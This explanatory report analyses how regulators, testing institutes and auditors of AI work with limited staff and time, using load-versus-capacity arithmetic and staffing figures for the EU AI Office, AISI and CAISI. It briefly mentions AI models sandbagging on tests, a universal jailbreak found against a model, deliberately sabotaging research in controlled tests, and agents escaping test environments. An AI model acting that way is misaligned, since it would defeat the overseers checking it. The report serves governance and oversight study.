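# Sustainable or Exhaustive AI Oversight When Governance Capacity Is Limited

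## What an overseer's capacity is and how it can be spent

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking AI systems, and the companies that build them, for faults that could do serious harm, and stepping in when one is found. An overseer is anyone who does this work, such as a regulator, a government testing institute, an outside auditor, or a review team inside the company itself. Overseers often have more to check than they have time for, and people disagree about how they should respond. Some favour a limited programme that staff can keep up for years. Others hold that certain risks are so grave that someone must check every case, whatever the strain. A third group would rather address the shortage by finding more reviewers or reducing the work.

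*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong, and identifies several levels of it. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report oversees the system in real time. A developer who notices its accuracy falling over many reports and retrains it works on the system as a whole, while a compliance officer enforces the rules that apply to it. The paper lists available time and resources among the organisational conditions for effective oversight. The argument about limited capacity mostly concerns people who, unlike the radiologist, have to judge whole systems or companies.

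### Who does the checking

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots and agents. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can ask a developer for information, and the developer can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model directly. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* also permits an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks on the scale of the whole EU, particularly after an alert from the office's scientific panel.

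Regulators tend to begin with paperwork, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes their oversight as mainly retrospective and dependent on what the regulated firm supplies. It warns that the process can become mere formal compliance, and that reviewers cannot control anything without expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act.

Government testing institutes test the models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often give CAISI a model with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what it can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements. One of its tests simulates the computer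 network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI said in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had completed this test, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Outside auditors are the least developed group. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want private auditors to have deep access to confidential information so they can verify leading developers' safety claims, much as accountants verify a company's books. They acknowledge that this kind of auditing does not yet exist. Most outside evaluators get the same access as an ordinary user.

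Developers' own reviewers see more than other overseers but are the least independent. Their work includes reading AI-written code before it is used, checking analyses of experiments and reviewing training logs. Brundage and colleagues note that these teams face commercial pressure to narrow a review's scope or sign off early.

### What a check consists of

A check can take anywhere from an afternoon with a document to several years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels", which give a fair idea of this range.

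An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors query several versions of a model through its programming interface (API), run private tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks, and do some red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the system misbehave). They also read documents the company provides and interview a few key staff. The second level takes months at least. Auditors rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations to check whether it ran them as described, read training logs and records of decisions, and look for sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability on a test. The third level is a multiyear engagement with full access to the models' internals, and the fourth adds continuous verification strong enough to catch a company that is actively lying. Brundage and colleagues consider neither the third nor the fourth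 level feasible yet.

European law already provides for deep access, at least on paper. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows an evaluation to cover a model's source code, its weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. Evaluators need time to use this access, and reading source code takes longer than reading a summary.

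A single company can also involve more than one item to check. A developer may run a flagship product, several research models and special versions for particular customers, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor who looks only at the flagship can judge it correctly and still misjudge the company. An accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because a new tool or a loosened filter can change how a system behaves. An overseer responsible for ten companies may therefore have far more than ten items to check, and may need to check some of them again.

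### Hours against items

Oversight capacity is the skilled time an overseer has in a given period to review items at the depth the task needs. Load is the number of items to check multiplied by the reviewing time each one needs. Coverage is the share of items the overseer checks at all, and depth is the time and access it gives to each. The detection rate is the probability that a check finds a serious fault when one is present.

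Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the relation between load and capacity in one line:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that require review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one item needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Naito was writing about patent offices, courts and scientific journals that receive growing numbers of AI-assisted submissions, and calls the constraint an "uncalibrated hypothesis" about institutions. The arithmetic also applies to the oversight of AI systems, but Naito's premise that anyone may submit and that nothing ties the volume to what reviewers can handle applies less well. Few companies build the most advanced models, and legislators can change V by deciding which systems the rules cover.

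Suppose an overseer has 1,000 hours a year to review 100 systems, and a proper check of each takes 25 hours. Checking them all would take 2,500 hours. Naito's coverage ratio, C / (V × L), is therefore 1,000 / (100 × 25) = 0.4, which means the overseer has 40% of the time it needs.

Real capacity is usually somewhat lower, because one specialist's hours can't replace another's. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) deals with the authorities that run regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes in which firms try out AI systems. These authorities need technical, legal and fundamental-rights expertise for the same case. If only 200 of the 1,000 hours belong to people who can test a model, and each check needs ten hours of testing, the overseer can complete only 20 checks, however many lawyers it employs.

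Unexpected events also use capacity. Slack is capacity that an overseer leaves unassigned to handle them. (Naito uses the word differently, for the initial ratio of capacity to load.) By holding back 100 hours, the overseer in the example gives up four full checks but can investigate a serious incident without disturbing the rest of its plan. If it has assigned every hour in advance, it has to drop four checks to investigate the incident, and the systems left unchecked may well be those last in the queue rather than the least dangerous.

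### Three ways out

When load exceeds capacity, the overseer can keep the same depth and check fewer systems, in this case 40 of the 100 at 25 hours each. This option is the basis of the case for bounded oversight, a regime that limits what it checks so that its load stays within its capacity for years. Nobody checks the other 60 systems, so the case depends heavily on hoping that the overseer can pick the right 40 and that the developers of the rest behave well because they might have been picked.

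The overseer can instead keep all 100 systems on the list and give each of them ten hours. Exhaustive oversight, a regime that must check every item in its remit whatever its capacity, leads to this if the staff does not grow. Its defenders argue that leaving 60 systems unexamined is unacceptable because a single missed system could cause a catastrophe. They do not ask for thin checks, but if a rule requires full coverage and the budget fixes the hours, each check must become shallower unless the reviewers try to squeeze 2,500 hours of work into 1,000.

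How the two compare depends on how much a shorter check misses. If the overseer picks systems at random, the share of faults it catches is coverage times the detection rate. If a 25-hour check finds 80 per cent of serious faults, forty such checks catch 32 per cent of all serious faults. The hundred short checks do better only if ten hours is enough to find more than 32 per cent. The overseer doesn't see what it missed in either case. Naito argues more generally that an institution responds to the errors it detects, so poor detection can look from the inside like a shortage of errors.

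The third option is to add hours or reduce the time each check needs. With another 1,500 hours, from new staff or outside experts, the overseer could check every system properly. It could also shorten each check, for example by requiring documentation in a standard format or automating routine tests. Doing both would work too. Adding 600 hours and cutting the time per system from 25 to 16 hours would close the gap exactly, since 100 × 16 = 1,600. But a reform reduces the time a proper check needs only if the 16-hour check finds as much as the 25-hour check did.

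Naito's own proposal acts on V by capping the amount of work that enters review in each period and making the surplus wait. Applied to AI systems, this would delay developers, but it could keep each system off the market until it was reviewed. Checking only a sample would leave the remaining systems in use unexamined.

### What is needed, what is possible and what gets done

Having staff hours available for oversight is different from achieving it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in its account of AI companies where AI systems are taking over more of the research. It defines oversight as somebody understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much of this the situation calls for, and oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise and monitoring tools as well as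 labour. The oversight gap is demand minus the oversight people actually achieve.

That subtraction deliberately leaves out capacity, because an organisation may have enough people to do a review and still forgo it to save money or through negligence. Outside overseers also need access to the model, which a company's own staff mostly have already. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to AISI for testing before release. According to the institute's director, no organisation outside the United States had access, so extra testers in London would have made no difference. The following month, The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported the British AI minister as saying that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including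 Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

An overseer may also have only partial access to a model, which a count of models tested would not show. When AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the model's refusals, in six hours. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) sharply criticised this failing.

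In the example, suppose the overseer loses 200 of its 1,000 hours waiting for access. It then does 800 hours of checking against a demand of 2,500, which leaves a gap of 1,700 hours. Lack of capacity accounts for 1,500 of these, and only more reviewers or less load will remove them. Recovering the other 200 requires a legal right of entry or a better relationship with the developer.

All of this is hard to measure. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers divide their working time, which would show how much oversight people do but not how attentively they do it. They also propose that companies randomly sample AI-generated work, record what kind of human review each piece had, and count the defects found then or later. A rising defect rate would suggest a widening gap, although defects that are never found would not be counted. To measure capacity, they suggest instructing an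 AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and recording how often the company's safeguards catch it.

Demand is the hardest to determine. Chan and colleagues consider only whether it rises or falls, not its absolute level, because people disagree about how much cost and delay oversight is worth. The 25 hours in the example depend on such a judgement. Someone who thinks ten hours per system is enough would calculate a load of exactly 1,000 hours and conclude that the overseer has no problem.

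### Between the two ends

Most real regimes fall somewhere on a scale from bounded to exhaustive oversight. The overseer with 1,000 hours might give each of the ten most dangerous systems 60 hours, then spend the remaining 400 on full checks of 16 of the other 90. Its regime would be exhaustive for the ten and bounded for the rest. This looks like an attractive compromise if someone can identify the ten most dangerous systems beforehand.

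The EU's arrangement for general-purpose models is similar. All developers of these models have duties under the AI Act, and those whose models carry systemic risk have more. The AI Office may evaluate models directly but does not have to. Brundage and colleagues recommend their lowest assurance level for advanced AI in general and, as a near-term goal, the next level up for the companies closest to the state of the art. They would also vary the timing of reviews, with periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as a company's safety culture, fresh reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

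Dividing an overseer's hours is thus part of designing a regime, as *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* argues about regulators' resources generally. The wording of a law settles only part of that design. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that enforcement of the AI Act ultimately depends on the institutional capacity of the responsible authorities, so in a year when staff are short, they may check only a few developers even if a duty binds them all.

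## How scarce oversight capacity for AI is

In autumn 2026, the EU office with the strongest legal powers over advanced AI had about 40 people in its safety unit, and the US government's testing centre ran on $10 million a year. These figures are a rough guide to how scarce oversight capacity is, because overseers rarely publish how many hours of skilled review they have, and headcounts include lawyers, managers and other staff as well as people who can test a model.

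### The EU AI Office

Published totals for the AI Office's staff range from 125 to 145, mainly because they date from different months. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125 staff in September 2025, with plans to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. The European Commission's website still gave that figure in May 2026, when it was probably out of date. Before the office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 people, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That August, a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to Dagens PS's Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

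Roughly a quarter of these people supervise the most capable models, whichever of the four counts below is right. The office has six units, including one for robotics, and the relevant one is AI Safety. Virkkunen counted over 40 people in it, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 for the unit that would carry out evaluations. Dagens PS cites the AI researcher Théophile Touzet's estimate that about 35 staff work specifically on supervising the most powerful models. In late September the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. All four figures probably describe much the same group, and the lower ones may leave out people in the unit who do other work.

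It is harder to tell where the 38 posts that the EU added in the summer went. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, the EU was expanding the AI Office by 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. If all of them had joined the safety unit at once, it would have had nearly 80 people by September. The total for August was also only slightly higher than Virkkunen's earlier one. Most of the 38 had therefore probably not started yet, or were going to other units. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the office was already planning to hire 53 extra staff in November 2025, and the 38 may overlap with them. Adding the 38 to the 53, or either of them to the 145, may therefore count the same people twice.

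Lawfare cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The comparable current figure is 35 to 40, because the total of 145 includes everybody in the office. Supervisory staff would therefore have to quadruple in about four years, growing by some 41 per cent a year. In September 2026 AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reported that eight safety think tanks had made the same demand in an open letter. The number recommended depends on how deeply one thinks the office should examine each model, and people who want strict supervision will naturally arrive at a high one.

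The office's workload has also been growing. Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities in 2025. Since then, a set of amendments to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, has made the office responsible for AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and for those built into very large online platforms. In late August 2026, it sent formal questions about training data to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and a separate set about safety and security to other developers.

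### Testing institutes and other regulators

CAISI, the US testing centre, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget of 10 million dollars a year is about an eighth of that of Britain's AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article also reports that the centre's director lost his job in April within days of getting it, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute has been standing in since then. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Some people fear for the centre's independence, while others hope that the move will bring it more money.

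AISI is much larger, with around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's 46.5 million euros. The AI Office can compel developers to cooperate, which AISI cannot, but its safety unit has less than half as many people as AISI has technical staff.

Many other regulators deal with AI as one part of a wider job. Britain has at least 13 of them, including the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which handles all kinds of discrimination, including discrimination by automated systems. Its budget has stood at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed for its statutory duties. Its chair told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the freeze amounted to a 35 per cent cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs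 told*. That leaves about £11 million in 2012 money for all its work. She asked for more money but not for new powers. The regulators at the hearing thought that existing law covered most AI discrimination, but that they lacked the capacity to look for it before somebody complained.

The US Defense Department has a division to oversee its responsible use of AI. In February 2026, the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April.

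National authorities in the EU are at an even earlier stage. They will enforce most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, and governments had until 2 August 2025 to set up the arrangements. By early 2026, only nine of the 27 countries had officially designated their authorities and ten more were in the process, according to Króliński's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. A briefing from the European Parliament's think tank, cited in the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), gives a figure of eight for March 2026. That figure doesn't conflict with Króliński's because it covers a separate step, notifying the Commission of a single contact point. In a country that has taken neither step, it may be unclear whose staff to count.

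### Why money is slow to help

An overseer can have the money for a post and plenty of applicants and still fail to fill it. Applications to be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The Commission received dozens but had appointed no one by May 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. The job was still vacant in December 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. The AI Safety unit had only just got a head, 18 months after the office opened.

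Pay is part of the difficulty in hiring. Transformer found AI Office jobs advertised at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed. That is a decent salary in academia, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Rigid EU pay scales leave managers little room to offer a particular candidate more. A larger budget would let them offer more posts at the same salaries, which doesn't help much if the people they want are turning those salaries down.

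Recruitment at the Commission takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, told Transformer that some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and an informal wish to balance the 27 nationalities narrows the field further. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that the pool of European AI experts is already very small, and that many of them leave for better pay in the United States or prefer London or Paris to Brussels.

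Britain avoided several of these obstacles. AISI can pay more than the civil service normally does, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two members of the AI Office moved there in 2025, which helped Britain but left the total number of people overseeing AI unchanged. When specialists are this scarce, hiring by one overseer can easily leave another short of staff. Króliński explains that the Polish government used this argument for creating a single national AI authority, since it expected separate regulators to compete for the same few experts.

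Oversight capacity is also scarce outside Brussels and for less advanced models. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, based on interviews with staff at British regulators of many sizes, found difficulty attracting and keeping skilled people, gaps in knowledge, and poor coordination.

New reviewers also take up staff time before they save any. Suppose the overseer with 1,000 reviewing hours a year receives enough money to hire people who will eventually add 500. If recruitment takes nine months and training another three, the new reviewers add nothing in the first year. If existing staff spend 100 of their reviewing hours on interviews and training, the overseer does only 900 hours of reviewing that year.

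Hiring is especially hard while a government is reorganising an oversight body. Officials at the Pentagon office that houses the responsible-AI division told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The GAO had also urged the department to finish defining who belongs to its AI workforce, but the department had not done so as of September 2025.

Governments can cut oversight capacity much faster than they can build it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Some staffing later returned. The office tests all kinds of weapons, so this isn't strictly a case of AI oversight, but an experienced tester who leaves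 a government AI institute would be no easier to replace.

Outside experts are quicker to find than permanent staff. In 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists to support the AI Office, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Members serve for two years, and the office may appoint them to carry out evaluations. The panel adds much less capacity than 60 employees would, since most members presumably have other work. According to Lawfare, independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models are even scarcer than the office's own staff.

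### Attention and the growth of rules

All these obstacles could in principle be temporary. Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, gave a more general reason to expect a shortage in his 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. He thought designers of organisations often misread this as a shortage of information and built systems to produce more. In his view, a new computer or department reduces the demands on the rest of an organisation's attention only if it takes in more information than it passes on.

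This matters for rules that require AI companies to document what they do. A 300-page safety report may contain what a reviewer needs, but the reviewer still has to find it, and companies can now produce such reports much faster. In 2026, a Pentagon official said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time (Fortune, 2026). This saves no time for the people in Congress who are supposed to read the report, unless they also use AI to read it.

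Simon's argument establishes that any busy office has to ration attention, but not that the shortage gets worse. The political scientists Christoph Knill, Yves Steinebach and their colleagues address the second point in their work on policy accumulation. In their account, democracies adopt new policies much more readily than they abolish old ones, while the agencies that apply them do not grow at the same pace. Politicians have an incentive to keep adding laws because they can claim credit on the day a law passes, and if an agency later turns out to lack the staff for it, voters may blame the agency.

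Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues tested part of this account in *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities* (2024) by comparing the social and environmental policies awaiting implementation with the administrative capacity available in 21 OECD countries over more than 40 years. The gap varied between countries. It was smaller where the officials who made policy also helped implement it, and where implementing agencies could easily raise concerns with policymakers. Accumulation is therefore a strong tendency, but good organisation can restrain it.

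An agency with more rules than it can apply has to favour some over others, which Knill and Steinebach call policy triage. It may apply one rule fully, postpone another and neglect a third. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division seems to have done this. Its working council, which brings together AI officials from across the department, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Staff told the GAO they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Meanwhile, officials in four parts of the department were struggling with problems that closer collaboration might have eased.

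The AI Office faces a similar choice on a larger scale. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Dagens PS that the Commission must resist putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. She wants the office to consider the whole range of risks. But the unit that supervises the most capable models has about 40 people, so attention to one risk leaves less for the others.

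It is less clear how well the theory of accumulation fits AI law, which is only a few years old. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office new duties, as the theory would predict. But it also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which shows that legislators sometimes reduce the work of oversight, or at least delay it.

### When load grows faster than staff

Knill and Steinebach's work suggests that load tends to outgrow capacity. Naito tries to work out when it would overtake it. The model adds time to the comparison of load and capacity. Load W starts at W₀ and grows by the same percentage g every year, like compound interest. Capacity C starts at C₀ and gains the same number of hours every year, a fraction a of its original size. After t years they are:

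W(t) = W₀(1 + g)^t

C(t) = C₀(1 + at)

Naito proves that if g is above zero, load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity the overseer starts with. This is because load grows by a larger amount each year, while capacity grows by the same amount. For example, if an overseer starts with twice the capacity it needs and adds a tenth of its original staff every year, and load grows by 30 per cent a year, load overtakes capacity in just under four years.

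The date when load overtakes capacity depends only weakly on the overseer's starting capacity. If load grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity delays that date by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Each further delay of that length requires another doubling, so an office of 40 reviewers would have to double three times, to 320, to gain less than eight years. Even a permanent 95 per cent cut in load would delay the date by only 11.4 years.

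Slowing the growth in load helps more. If load grew by 15 per cent instead of 30, an overseer with fixed capacity would have nearly twice as long before the load exceeded it. This is the main reason Naito wants to limit how much work enters review.

The conclusion is less alarming when load grows slowly. The number of reports that Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO data that Fortune cites, which is growth of only 5.3 per cent a year. At that rate, doubling capacity would be enough to keep up with the added load for more than 13 years, enough time to train a new generation of reviewers.

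Naito doesn't know how fast the load in AI oversight is growing. The paper includes a simulation in which the volume of work grows by 10 to 27 per cent a year, the time each item needs grows by 10 to 40 per cent, and hiring adds 10 to 20 per cent of the original capacity each year. In the median of 100,000 runs, load overtakes capacity in year five. That result follows from the assumed ranges, and Naito presents it as an exploration of them, not as a prediction of when any real institution will fall behind.

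The assumption that capacity grows in a straight line may also be wrong. A small office can grow at a compound rate for a while, and as long as it grows faster than the load, the load never overtakes it. The AI Office's total staff rose from about 125 to about 145 between September 2025 and August 2026. That increase of about 16 per cent would be too slow to keep up with a load growing by 30 per cent. Pour Demain's target of 160 supervisors implies growth of about 41 per cent a year until 2030, which would be faster than the load, but no government will keep enlarging an office at that pace for decades.

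Naito assumes open submission, which makes sudden surges possible. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The assumption suits frontier AI poorly, because the number of frontier developers won't grow that much in a month.

The important unknown for an overseer of frontier models is how much longer each check takes from one year to the next. Checks may well be getting longer, since an AI agent that works for hours with software tools gives a tester far more to examine than a chatbot answering a single question. But Naito found no direct evidence on how fast review time per item grows, even in the fields the paper covers. When the simulation holds that time constant and limits the number of submissions, load stays within capacity for all 30 years. A handful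 of developers releasing models at a steady rate would have a similar effect, although the overseer doesn't decide how many models they release.

Other parts of AI oversight are more open. Any firm can put a high-risk system on the European market, so the national authorities are more like Naito's patent offices. Even the AI Office is partly open, since anyone may complain to it about a suspected breach within its remit. Language models make complaints easy to write, including bad ones. Naito's proposition therefore applies best to the regulation of ordinary AI systems and rather poorly to that of the few models that could do the most damage.

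### Scarcity as a political choice

Oversight capacity for AI may be scarce simply because governments could afford far more but choose not to pay for it. They pay for oversight in other fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 940 million dollars in 2024 and nearly 3,000 staff. The safety branch of the Federal Aviation Administration employs more than 7,000 people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends about 7 billion dollars a year on food, medicines and devices together, and nearly half of that comes from fees paid by companies. In the 2025 financial year, the FDA charged 4.3 million dollars to review one new drug application with clinical data. CAISSI's annual budget would cover little more than two such fees.

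Totals like these are a crude comparison because the older regulators have more to oversee, so it helps a little to divide by the number of things each one oversees. The nuclear commission has about 30 staff for each of the country's 94 power reactors, though many of them work on other things, such as nuclear materials and waste. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Divided equally among them, the AI Safety unit's 40 people would come to about one and a half per company. Some signatories are far from the frontier and need less attention than a reactor does, but a twentyfold difference is hard to explain by the nature of the work alone.

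Comparisons within a single government are more informative, because the pay scales and hiring rules are the same. In December 2024 the German MEP Axel Voss complained in the European Business Review that Virkkunen had promised 200 staff by the end of 2025 to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Voss wanted at least as many for the AI Office's compliance and safety units. Lawfare confirms that the Commission's platform team had access to a larger staff. If the Commission can find people to enforce one digital law, its hiring rules can't fully explain the shortage under another. However, the platform team could draw on colleagues with years of experience in competition law, and the Commission has no comparable group of people who know how to test a frontier model.

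Other shortages result from government decisions. Poland's finance ministry objected to the cost of an independent office to support the new AI authority, so the government put the support staff inside the digital ministry, which sets AI policy. Successive British governments froze the equality regulator's budget. Hegseth ordered cuts to the weapons-testing office, projecting savings of $300 million a year.

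Britain is the best evidence that a determined government can build capacity quickly. AISI launched in 2023 and grew to around 250 people within about two years. Funding helped, as did the freedom to spend it differently. According to AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. It offered higher pay, accepted foreign applicants, and recruited people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

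That approach would be harder if every government followed it at once. Nuclear and medicines regulators have had decades to develop their methods, and universities train new engineers and pharmacologists for them every year. Far fewer people have the skills to oversee AI, and the companies under review want to hire most of them. If the US, EU and UK all tripled their oversight budgets, they would spend much of the money outbidding one another for the same people.

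The argument that oversight capacity is scarce by political choice is nonetheless convincing for the present level of capacity, particularly in the United States. CAISI's budget could grow tenfold and still be only about a ninth of what the country spends on its nuclear regulator. Nobody has yet measured how quickly the work of oversight is growing, so it is unclear how many years a budget of that size would be adequate.

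## The case for bounded and durable oversight

Because an overseer with limited capacity must leave some things unchecked, supporters of bounded oversight want it to choose them deliberately, explain the choice in public, and keep the programme small enough for the same staff to run for years. The idea is older than AI regulation. Financial, environmental and safety regulators call it risk-based regulation, which means directing inspection and enforcement at the largest estimated risks instead of spreading them evenly over every firm and rule. Few of its advocates use the word "sustainable", and they write more about how to choose what to check than about how long a programme will last.

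### Where the idea comes from

Malcolm Sparrow, a former British police detective who teaches at Harvard, set out a practical version of bounded oversight in *The Regulatory Craft* (2000). Agencies have far more law to enforce than people to enforce it, so their officials constantly exercise discretion. He advises them to pick important problems, fix them, and then tell everybody. He uses "problem" to mean a specific pattern of harm, not a rule or a type of firm. A team defines the problem, decides how to measure success, tries a remedy and adjusts it. Eventually it closes the project, which frees its members for other work.

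An AI overseer following this advice might work on the problem of AI agents breaking out of their test environments, count how often that happens, and keep working on it until the number falls. It wouldn't try to check every developer against every security duty.

Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, two British legal scholars, are more cautious. In *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (2010), they argue that regulators have always had to select which rules to enforce and where, and that a risk-based framework makes this selection explicit and systematic. They also warn that such frameworks lead regulators to focus on familiar risks over new ones and to neglect small risks that add up. They want regulators to keep assessing their own performance and to change their priorities as firms and circumstances change.

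Neither work is about AI, but people in the field now make similar arguments. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk. Because the AI Office has so few enforcement staff, she wants their time "concentrated on the small number of providers developing the most capable models". She also wants the office to act before a major incident forces it to.

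### The argument step by step

When an overseer has more duties than time, its staff end up choosing which to do, perhaps by taking the easiest file, the loudest complaint or whatever arrived first. If an overseer with time to check only 40 of its 100 systems takes them in order of arrival, the other 60 go unchecked because their developers filed late, however dangerous the systems are. A developer with something to hide could file late on purpose.

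If the overseer publishes its reasons for choosing the 40 systems it will check, people can challenge them. A biologist might point out that none of the 40 will be tested for help with pathogens. Legislators can see how much is going unchecked and decide whether to fund more checks. A year later, the overseer can compare its choices with the incidents that happened. It may want to publish its criteria without naming the systems, since a developer who knows its system won't be checked has less reason to be careful.

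Examining each system in depth should also make the overseer better at its work. A tester who spends 25 hours with a model has time to follow up an odd result and may recognise the same fault more quickly in the next model, while a tester with ten hours is more likely to finish the standard list and move on. But it is hard to show how much of a tester's learning comes from depth, and someone who has looked briefly at 100 systems may have noticed patterns that someone who has studied 40 closely has not.

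Slack is easier to defend with arithmetic. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, jobs arrive at random, vary randomly in length, and go to a single team in order of arrival. The average wait before a job starts is:

wait = average job length × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the team's time already taken up. With 25-hour jobs and a team that is busy 80 per cent of the time, the average wait is 100 hours. At 95 per cent it is 475 hours, almost five times as long. An overseer can move an urgent incident to the front, but the jobs it interrupts then wait longer.

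A hospital in Missouri found that slack can increase the amount of work done. *Scarcity* (2013), by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, describes how the hospital's operating rooms were fully booked, so every emergency upset the schedule and staff often operated late into the night. The hospital set one room aside for unplanned surgery and could then handle about 5 per cent more cases overall. Emergencies arrive at a hospital every day, so the spare room was rarely idle for long. But a small AI overseer may go months without a serious incident, so its slack will be harder to defend at budget time.

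Finally, reviewers who leave take knowledge with them. Someone who questioned a developer last year knows what it promised and which answers were vague, and much of that is never recorded. Turnover also wastes capacity directly. Suppose, as before, that a post takes nine months to fill and a new reviewer needs three months of training. If reviewers stay for 18 months, the post is productive for 15 of every 27 months, or 56 per cent of the time. If they stay for five years, the figure is 83 per cent. A manageable workload is only one reason to stay, though, and it won't keep a reviewer who leaves for higher pay at an AI company.

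### Where an extra hour does most good

A bounded programme still needs a way to divide its hours. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) proposes one for workflows in which AI systems pass work to each other, such as one model writing code and another checking it. It recommends assigning scarce review, by people or models, to the stage where the expected improvement is largest. The paper measures improvement by the best quality the whole workflow can reach, or by how long it can run before someone has to intervene.

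A simplified example with two separate AI tools shows how this differs from reviewing whatever is worst. If a tool gets a share s of its work right, and a reviewer catches and corrects a share c of its errors, reviewing everything raises the share of correct work by:

gain = (1 − s) × c

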